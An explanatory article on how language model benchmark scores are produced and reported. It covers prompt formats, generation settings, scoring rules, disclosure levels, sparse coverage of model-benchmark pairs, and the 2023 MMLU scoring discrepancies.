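# Transparent and Standardised Reporting of Language Model Evaluations

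## What lies behind a benchmark score?

Transparent and standardised reporting of language model evaluations means testing different models under the same stated conditions and publishing the prompts, settings and answers that produced their scores. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text, called the completion. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to measure what these models can do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers.

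Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to measuring sticks and standardised tests. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that people use the resulting numbers to rank models, decide whether a model is fit for deployment and weigh the need for regulation. They usually see one figure, such as 57.1%. Several steps lead to that figure, and at each step someone makes a choice that can change it. A single exam question is enough to illustrate all of these steps.

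### The question

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. One of its anatomy questions reads: "Which of the following terms describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state?" The options are (A) anabolism, (B) catabolism, (C) tolerance and (D) homeostasis, and the correct answer is D.

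Before any model sees this question, people have decided that anatomy belongs in the test, that this question is a fair sample of it, and which option counts as correct. They have also chosen a multiple-choice format because free-text answers are hard to score automatically. A model can word a correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Four fixed options avoid it because a simple program can check whether the model chose the correct letter.

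A broader choice is which use case the question represents. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the Stanford project known as HELM, calls a use case to be tested a "scenario" and describes each one by its task, domain and language. Here the task is question answering, the domain is anatomy exam material and the language is English.

### The prompt

The model does not receive the question as the dataset stores it. An evaluator first builds a prompt around it. The version in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* has five parts:

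| Part of the prompt | Content for the anatomy item | What the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." | Whether to name the topic, and in what words |
| Solved example | A question about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, with its options and the correct letter, C | How many examples to include, which ones and in what order |
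| Test question | The homeostasis question, after the label "Question:" | Labels, spacing and line breaks |
| Options | The four terms, lettered A to D | Whether to show all the options together |
| Answer cue | The word "Answer:" with nothing after it | The form in which the model should reply |

A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. The printed sample has one example, while HELM's standard is five. The examples show the model what an answer looks like, so it is less likely to reply with something other than one of the four letters. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five fixed questions per subject as examples. HELM uses the same examples for every item in a scenario, then repeats the run twice with different examples to see how much the result depends on them.

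The wording of the rest of the prompt varies too. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, compares three prompts for one MMLU question. The code from MMLU's creators puts the question directly after the topic line. HELM adds the label "Question:". At the time, a third program, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, left out the topic line and put "Choices:" before the options.

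In the exam format, which HELM calls the joint approach, the prompt lists all four options and the model answers with a letter. Evaluators can also use the separate approach, in which they pair the question with one option at a time and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a continuation. The anatomy item then takes four queries instead of one.

Few evaluators write all this from scratch. They use a harness, which is software that builds the prompts, queries the model and scores the answers. Examples are HELM and EleutherAI's lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues maintain. A harness comes with default settings, which its makers also had to choose. For lm-eval, the maintainers first follow any procedure that model trainers widely agree on, then a clear official implementation if one exists. They do this partly because model trainers are harder to persuade to change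 their habits than evaluators are.

### The settings and the completion

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The harness or the model's provider then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. Generation settings control this process.

The best known of them is temperature. If the model gives token *i* a raw score zᵢ, the probability of picking that token at temperature T is

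pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

At a temperature (T) of 1, the software samples tokens using the model's own probabilities. A higher temperature spreads the choice over more tokens, and a lower one concentrates it on the most likely ones. By convention, a temperature of 0 means the software always takes the most probable token.

For the anatomy item, HELM sets the temperature to 0 and the maximum length to one token. Suppose the model returns "D". One token is enough for a letter, but not for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models do. Such a model would reach the limit before it gave a letter, and the harness would mark the item wrong. The limit is a setting of the harness, not a property of the model, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) stresses, so the evaluator has to fit it to the task. For summaries of news articles, HELM sets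 the maximum length to 128 tokens and the temperature to 0.3.

Evaluators cannot control every condition that affects a score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), warns that outputs can vary even at temperature 0, for example because a provider processes requests in batches. Providers may also serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to note the provider, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning requested and whether the model's safeguards were on.

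### From completion to published number

Next the harness has to extract an answer. With a one-letter reply this looks trivial, yet Hugging Face describes three ways of doing it for MMLU. The original code does not use generated text at all. It compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer. HELM compares the text that the model generated with the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness, as it stood in January 2023, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and wording together. It obtained each one by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

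log P(answer) = log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …

Each additional token lowers this sum, so an evaluator may divide it by the number of tokens to avoid penalising long answers for their length.

These rules can score the same model differently. In an example from Hugging Face, a model's most likely next word is "Zygote", but the correct letter has the highest probability among the four answer letters. The original MMLU code awards a point for this, while HELM's code does not. When a model writes a full solution to a mathematics problem, the evaluator needs another rule to extract the answer, such as taking the last number in the text or the number after an agreed marker.

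A metric is the rule that then gives the extracted answer an item score. With exact match, the correct answer, D, earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the evaluator runs several trials of each item, a further rule must combine them, such as the mean, a majority vote, or pass@k. Pass@k counts an item as solved when at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

The published number is usually an aggregate score, a single figure that summarises many items. For exact match, it is the mean of the item scores. Liang and colleagues give an example of an evaluation run with an exact match of 0.571, which is the 57.1% above. The same example reports 0.551 for robustness, which measures accuracy when the text contains changes such as typing errors, and 0.221 for calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Anyone who publishes only the 57.1% has chosen to report accuracy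 and leave out robustness and calibration.

If a benchmark's items are a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions, the standard error of a score is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the proportion of correct answers and N is the number of items. MMLU has at least 100 test questions per subject. With exactly 100 questions and a score of 57.1%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a model scoring 60% would not be clearly better. Running the same questions through the model several times measures how much its answers change between runs, not this sampling error.

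Combining the scores from MMLU's 57 subjects also requires choosing whether to average over items or over subjects. If one subject has 100 items and a score of 90%, and another has 300 items and a score of 50%, the average is 60% over items and 70% over subjects. MMLU's official script averages over items. According to Biderman and colleagues, the choice changes MMLU results by several percentage points, and researchers often do not report which average they use.

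### Three levels of disclosure

An evaluator who has finished the anatomy run can choose how much of it to publish. The levels below follow the structure of *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a schema, a fixed list of fields and formats, for recording evaluation results.

| Level | What the evaluator publishes for the anatomy run |
|---|---|
| Score alone | The model's name, the benchmark's name and "57.1%" |
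| Score with configuration | The same figure, plus the model version and provider, the prompt template and solved examples, the generation settings, the extraction rule, the metric and averaging method, the harness version and the name of whoever ran the test |
| Item-level data | All of the above, plus a record for each item: the original question, the exact prompt, the completion "D", the correct answer and the score of 1 |

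A reader who has only the score can compare it with chance, which is 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options, and with other scores published for the same benchmark. The reader cannot tell whether those scores come from the same prompts and scoring code. On less familiar benchmarks, the reader may not even know whether a higher score is better. Batzner and colleagues note that 0.31 is a good result if the metric is toxicity and a poor one if it is the share of programming tasks solved.

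The configuration lets a reader check whether two scores are comparable, notice a length limit that was too tight, and repeat the run if they have access to the model. It also shows whether the result came from the model's developer (first-party) or from someone independent (third-party). Readers may wrongly assume that an unstated setting had its usual value, so the schema of Batzner and colleagues marks unknown settings as unknown. Even a complete configuration doesn't show whether the harness read the completions correctly.

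Item-level data lets readers check this. They can recompute the 57.1%, apply a different extraction rule to the same completions without querying the model again, look for faulty questions, and see which items one model solved and another missed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends storing the original question separately from the text the model received, because turning one into the other can introduce errors. The records also need to include the configuration, because NAAIMES cautions that nobody may be able to interpret the logs later without the model version, code version and settings. A reader who doubts that the model produced these completions still has to run the test again.

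### Reproducing, comparing and judging

How much disclosure readers need depends on their purpose. Reproducing a result, comparing models and judging what a test measures require different evidence, but discussions of benchmark scores often conflate these aims. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, lists validity, transparency and reproducibility together and states that consistent practices for them "are only beginning to emerge".

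Reproducing the anatomy result means running the test again and getting 57.1%, or a figure within the expected variation. This requires the configuration, access to the same model and, preferably, the code. Biderman and colleagues consider publishing the full prompts necessary but not sufficient, because so many other details affect the score. Reproduction can also become impossible when companies update or withdraw the models they offer online, which is why HELM records the time of each query. Even a successful reproduction proves fairly little about the quality of the evaluation. If the answer key wrongly gave C for the homeostasis question, every careful repetition would reproduce the mistake.

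Comparing two models' scores requires knowing whether a difference comes from the models or from how they were tested. NAAIMES holds that scoring should always be the same for all models, while the choice of prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Identical prompts show how models respond to identical input. Finding the most that each model can do may require adapting the prompt and settings to each one, which is known as elicitation. The one-token limit on the anatomy item applies equally to all models but denies some of them the room to reason. A side-by-side comparison of two models still holds for the models as they were, even if both later leave the market and no one can reproduce it.

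A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge of anatomy. A model may choose "homeostasis" because it knows some physiology, because the other three options look wrong, or because it saw this question during training on the web pages where the students found it. The model answers D and earns the point in all three cases, so repeating the run or testing more models under the same conditions will not show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires examining the items and answers closely and gathering evidence from outside the test, such as whether models with high anatomy scores also do better on the medical questions that people actually ask them.

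## How few tests have models had in common?

Two models can be compared directly only if both have been evaluated on the same test, and in 2022 they often had not been. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) reports that developers had used 405 datasets in total to evaluate more than 40 language models, including the 30 that HELM itself tested and others such as Google's PaLM.

Even so, some prominent models, such as Google's T5 and Anthropic's early model Anthropic-LM, were introduced in papers that had no dataset in common. The team knew of no public results for J1-Grande from AI21 Labs, YaLM from Yandex or a large model from Cohere.

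Even when two models were tested on the same dataset, their developers had often used different methods. In HellaSwag, for example, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. T5 was tested on it after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, while OpenAI's davinci was tested with prompting alone. The HELM team did not blame anyone for this, since few-shot prompting was not yet popular when Google's researchers wrote the T5 paper.

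### Coverage and overlap

To put a number on the problem, picture a table with one row for each model and one column for each scenario. A cell is filled if a result exists for that pair. Coverage is the share of filled cells:

coverage = filled cells / (models × scenarios)

The HELM team planned to measure several qualities besides accuracy on 16 core scenarios. It calculated that earlier work had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of them, or about three. For 30 models, that means about 86 of the 480 possible pairings of model and scenario had been tested.

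The real gap was wider, because the team counted any published result, regardless of how the model was tested. T5's row, for example, included results from a later Google paper about a different model, UL2. A model tested after fine-tuning and one tested with a zero-shot prompt would both have a filled cell, even though their scores are not comparable.

Comparing two models also requires scores for both on the same scenario, so low coverage limits comparisons more than it first appears. If developers had picked each of the 16 scenarios at random with a probability of 17.9%, two models would have shared 16 × 0.179² ≈ 0.5 scenarios on average. In reality, the results clustered. Many models had scores on HellaSwag and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, while several core scenarios had no scores for any model.

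### Averages over different tests

Averaging whatever each developer has published can mislead a reader who wants one number per model. In an invented example with four tests, the developer of model A publishes results for knowledge and reading, and the developer of model B publishes results for mathematics and coding.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 90% (published) | 92% |
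| Reading | 80% (published) | 84% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 60% (published) |
| Coding | 30% | 52% (published) |
| Average of the published scores | 85% | 56% |
| Average of all four tests | 60% | 72% |

Model B is better on every test, but its published average is 29 points lower. The published scores are all correct, but Model B's developer chose harder tests, so each average reflects both the model's ability and the tests' difficulty. Coverage in this example is 50%, nearly three times the figure HELM found, but the two models have no published test in common, so readers cannot tell from the published scores that Model B is better.

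### What HELM ran

The HELM team filled most of the empty cells by running the tests itself. The 30 models it tested came from 12 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Some were open, some were available only through commercial services, and a few, such as Anthropic-LM, were closed to the public.

The team tested the models on 16 core scenarios and 26 others that targeted particular abilities or risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the reproduction of copyrighted text. Of these 42 scenarios, 21 were new to mainstream language model evaluation.

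For each of the 16 core scenarios, the team set out to measure seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measured 98 of the 112 pairs of scenario and metric, or 87.5%. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2 model had the third-best accuracy, at 72.6%, but scored only 38.9% for robustness.

HELM's evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. This is more than the 1,260 possible pairings of 30 models and 42 scenarios, partly because HELM repeats runs with different solved examples. The runs involved 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens, or about 700 tokens per query. They required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test a closed model.

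HELM raised coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%, or about 461 of the 480 cells. The rest remained empty because of technical issues with specific models. HELM also gave every model the same kind of prompt, so its results are more comparable than the 86 or so that existed before.

Coverage only describes the models and scenarios in the table. HELM did not test PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, although the team expected both to be quite accurate. Adding them as two empty rows would have lowered coverage to 90%.

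### How full is the table today?

Developers now publish many results for each model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was released with 40 rows of language benchmark results and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with 43. But there are also far more benchmarks to choose from, and most combinations of model and benchmark still have no published result.

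The most extreme figure comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public collection of results from harnesses, leaderboards and community contributions. The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it has results for only 1.4% of the about 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs (49,865).

This figure overstates the problem for leading models. The corpus includes thousands of models, and the average one has results on fewer than nine benchmarks. Evaluators focus much of their attention on a small group of top models. In the related Every Eval Ever repository, Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. An empty cell also means only that no result reached the corpus. Someone may have published one in a paper, but software cannot easily read results in that format. Many of the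 empty pairs would be of little interest, such as an obsolete model on a test for the newest ones.

The share of model-benchmark pairs with a score depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included. By May 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had collected scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and model cards, and from several leaderboards. These scores covered 7.6% of the pairs. Coverage rose to 23.3% when they merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few results, and to 47.8% with a stricter filter. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had a similarly sparse table in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* after removing every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

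*SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a test of software design, surveyed the models that six leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) released between October 2025 and October 2026. It excluded small and specialised models and found 39 releases with results on at least one public coding benchmark. The table below compares this count with the others.

| Collection | Models | Benchmarks or scenarios | Filled cells | Coverage |
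|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM core scenarios, before its runs | 30 | 16 | about 86 | 17.9% |
| HELM core scenarios, after its runs | 30 | 16 | about 461 | 96.0% |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | 1,324 | 19.5% |
| Reuel and colleagues | 5,816 | 635 | 49,865 | 1.4% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, May 2026, unfiltered | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| The same, with at least 15 results per model and 8 per benchmark | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
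| The same, with at least 20 results per model and 12 per benchmark | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
| Updated collection, August 2026, with at least 15 and 8 results | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |
| HELM's public leaderboard, with at least 15 and 8 results | 83 | 207 | 9,776 | 56.9% |
| *SLR-Eval*, coding benchmarks in major releases | 39 | 26 | 173 | 17.1% |

HELM's leaderboard is much fuller than the collections of scattered public scores, even with the same filter. This is expected when one project runs many models on the same tests.

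The coding figure of 17.1% is close to what HELM found in 2022, but reporting may still have changed since then. Several of the 26 benchmarks appeared only in 2026, too late for the earliest releases, and 14 of the 26 featured in the releases of a single developer. Three coding benchmarks had results from all six major developers: Terminal-Bench (34 of the 39 releases), SWE-bench Pro (20) and DeepSWE (18). In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line. The survey merged different versions of the same benchmark, so two models with a Terminal-Bench score may not have taken quite the same test.

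Results outside coding also suggest that leading models share a small core of tests. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) plots 34 models from 10 laboratories on both SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Most of these scores came from the laboratories. The number of models with results in common falls quickly as more tests are included. In the data of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the largest group of models with results on the same four benchmarks had 42 members, while the largest group for 13 benchmarks had six.

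Models have had few multilingual tests in common. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. About a third reported no multilingual dataset, and 93% of the cells in the table of models and datasets were empty. The three most popular datasets, INCLUDE (knowledge), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (mathematics), each appeared in only four of the 23 reports.

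A buyer who needs a model for Swahili or Tamil will therefore rarely find two candidates with results on the same test. Even developers who focus on such languages do not always report results on shared tests. The Indian company Sarvam trained its model on 22 Indian languages, but its reported evaluation centres on its own new benchmark and includes no results on other widely used multilingual datasets. Uppadhyay and colleagues also found that only four of the 23 releases reported safety tests in several languages.

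### Why developers choose different tests

*InfiX-V1* (2026), a paper about a cheaper way of training models, describes benchmark suites as "usually inherited by convention". The researchers instead started with 44 candidate tests and counted how many of 24 earlier model reports had used each one. They also measured how much the scores fluctuated, how reliably each test separated models, and how much it duplicated other tests. They kept 23. Because popularity was one of the criteria, the procedure favoured tests on which other models already had results.

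A common reason for dropping a test is saturation, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. *SLR-Eval* records that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026. Several leading models have also scored above 90% on MMLU. Developers then have good reason to focus on harder tests.

When developers stop reporting a test because the leading models have saturated it, other models can be left with no test in common with the leaders. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example. Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported neither test for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. An old test that no longer separates the leaders could still show how far behind them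 a smaller model is. Dropping it also makes new models harder to compare with earlier ones, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that newer models often have results on different benchmarks than older ones.

Faults in a test are another legitimate reason to abandon it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally because it considered the grading of some tasks unreliable. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that looks for such faults. The system independently flagged both of the tasks that OpenAI had given as examples. But a replacement test may have more faults. The system flagged major problems in 21 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (4%) and in 85 of 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks (12%).

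Popular tests are also more exposed to contamination, in which a model encounters test items or their answers before the test. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven models across many languages and found signs of contamination in 45.5% of the model and language pairs for MGSM, a 2022 test, and in none for MILU, a 2024 test of knowledge in Indian languages. Detection is difficult in languages with little training data, so the second result does not prove that MILU is uncontaminated. Still, the pattern suggests that tests widely used for years, which allow the most comparisons between models, may also have the least trustworthy scores.

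Developers may also skip tests for reasons other than hiding a bad result. Running dozens of benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars and take days, and a company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to pay for a translation test.

Developers do have a motive to hide bad results, though, because a launch is also an advertisement, and they choose which scores to publish. In an early case, Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, both used the MMLU benchmark, but each picked the conditions that favoured its side. Google's December 2023 announcement of Gemini, which Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* criticised, presented Gemini Ultra as better than OpenAI's GPT-4, although the two scores came from different methods. Gemini's score used 32 sampled responses to each question, while GPT-4's used a prompt with five solved examples. Microsoft then publicised a more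 elaborate prompting method that put GPT-4 ahead by 0.06 points. Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra, so it could not try the same method on that model.

One case shows that developers have an incentive to withhold results, but not how often they do so. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because they do not see unpublished results. According to the assessment of Indian models, a missing score is often a deliberate choice and is not in itself evidence of poor performance. Unless the developer explains the omission, a reader cannot tell whether the benchmark was saturated, the test cost too much to run, the developer's focus had changed or the result was embarrassing.

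### Estimating the missing scores

Some researchers try to compare models without filling the empty cells. Ho and colleagues assume that each model *m* has a capability C and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The researchers then look for the values that best fit all the available scores at once.

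This works because some models share tests with each of two models that have no tests in common. In the invented example above, suppose a third model scored 85% on knowledge and reading and 45% on mathematics and coding. Its results would indicate that the second pair of tests is harder, so the method would raise model B's estimate relative to model A's. Without results like these to link the two pairs of tests, the method would have no basis for the adjustment.

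A single capability number cannot represent a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that used different setups for different models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead predict individual missing scores. They found that two underlying factors account for most of the variation between models in their data. The first roughly tracks general capability, and the second separates kinds of task. To check their method, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. When they allowed a five-point margin, the completed table preserved 92.1% of the rankings between pairs of models on the same benchmark.

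These predicted scores are accurate enough to help someone decide whether a test is worth running, but not to rank leading models that are two or three points apart. They also come without any answers to inspect, so readers cannot see where a model fails.

The check is also limited because the researchers hid only published scores. If developers tend to withhold their weakest results, the predictions for those results will be too high, and the check will not reveal the error.

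## Why does the same model get different scores on the same test?

Two scores on the same test may not be comparable. In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the MMLU test with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another, because the programs presented the questions and read the answers differently. Generation settings, the software that runs the model and the scoring rule can change scores just as much.

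### The MMLU dispute of 2023

Hugging Face ran a public ranking of models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, using EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Users noticed that LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was far lower there than in Meta's paper. In the discussion thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that the paper mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them. The person who had implemented the test for the paper then posted the prompt format.

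Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three programs. The table shows how each program would handle the anatomy question about homeostasis.

| | Code from MMLU's creators | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." | The same | None |
| Question | No label | Label "Question:" | Label "Question:" |
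| Options | Lettered A to D | Lettered A to D | Lettered A to D, under "Choices:" |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |
| What the program checks | Which of the four letters is most probable | Whether the model writes "D" | Which complete answer is most probable, such as "D. homeostasis" |

The last row can change the score even if the model's probabilities stay the same. Suppose a model gives the letter D a probability of 0.4 and the letter B 0.3. The original code picks D, which is correct. Suppose the model also gives "homeostasis" a probability of 0.6 after D, and "catabolism" 0.9 after B. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the harness picks B and marks the item wrong.

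| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The choice of implementation changed the models' order as well as their scores. Falcon 40B came third with the original code and HELM but first with the harness. The harness also lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest, so LLaMA 65B's lead over GPT-NeoX shrank from 38 points to under 16. These results contradict one participant in the thread, who argued that the absolute numbers hardly mattered because the leaderboard used the same prompt for every model and so preserved their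 order.

Scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, although the original code compares probabilities and HELM reads generated text. The harness differed from both in its prompt and its scoring, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code.

A less visible cause, also raised in the thread, is that a prompt with five solved examples can be longer than the model's input limit, in which case the software cuts part of it off. Cutting from the beginning removes some of the examples, while cutting from the end removes the question.

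Other experiments have varied only how the model's answer is obtained. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* compared putting all the options in one prompt (the joint approach) with presenting one option at a time (the separate approach). On HellaSwag, Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% with the separate approach and 30.2% with the joint one. The task in HellaSwag is to continue a passage, which is close to what a language model does anyway, so the separate approach suits it.

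On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, OPT-175B and Anthropic-LM scored almost the same with the separate approach, at 44.6% and 44.4%. With the joint approach, they scored 30.9% and 69.6%.

Newer models have the same problem in another form. Developers train chat models on text in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, but the fourth gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The fourth method used a chat template and compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply, where Qwen3-14B did not reliably put its letter. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so adding a fixed amount to every score would not correct for it. The fourth method was a mistake for Qwen3-14B, but even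 the three workable methods differed by up to two points.

### Prompt wording and solved examples

A language model computes each new token from everything in the prompt, so a label, a line break or an example can change its answer even when the question stays the same. Early models were very sensitive to such changes. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* warned in 2022 that the details of few-shot prompting could change one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

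In its own experiments, scores usually varied less. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst of the three sets of solved examples was less than three points. But on NaturalQuestions, where the model answers a question from a passage, OpenAI's davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Adding one example improved results in almost every scenario, but adding more did not consistently help.

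The team also varied the instructions and labels. One version gave Anthropic-LM a score of 67.3% on NaturalQuestions but lowered the open model BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%. The best format differed from model to model.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. In the most extreme case, this shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by 76 points. Models were still sensitive to formatting when they were larger, were given more examples or had been trained to follow instructions. Formats that worked well for one model were often no better than average for another, so using a single fixed format can favour some models by accident.

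Part of this sensitivity to the prompt came from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% across the templates when its answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct.

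The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order is identical, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, a conventional program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the language model judge's, so using a language model as judge was not essential for this.

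A model's total score can stay stable even when individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions had the same verdict every time, but the changes largely cancelled out in the average.

*CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, found the same pattern in newer models. It reworded each problem without changing the mathematics, and every model's accuracy stayed about the same. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the share of problems that each solved in both versions was noticeably lower than its accuracy on either version. For the more capable GPT-5.5, the drop was only 0.76%.

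Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond. All four use the same questions and answer options but differ in their instructions and default temperature.

| Program | Instructions to the model | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-eval | Think step by step | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then give the letter in a set format on the last line | 0.5 |
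| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Give the letter as the final answer | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Give the letter in a set format on the last line | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 answers on the 198-question test, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of a single program varied about as much. Developers' published scores on this test also matched independent results.

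Small open models can still be sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five solved examples in five different orders and got MMLU scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. The original order gave the lowest score. This was one experiment on one model, and Verma did not identify the cause, but it means that a report of "five-shot MMLU" can leave out a detail that changed the score by 34 points here.

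### Generation settings and token limits

The maximum answer length is the simplest setting and has the largest effect on scores. Verma changed only this setting when testing Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Maximum length in tokens | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
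| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The model needed about 290 tokens on average to work through a problem, and with a lower limit it often stopped before reaching the answer. Once nearly all the answers fitted, raising the limit further made almost no difference. In a second experiment, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven of the 1,319 answers and corrected none.

Reasoning models need a much higher token limit. With thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same Qwen3-8B used every token on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond.

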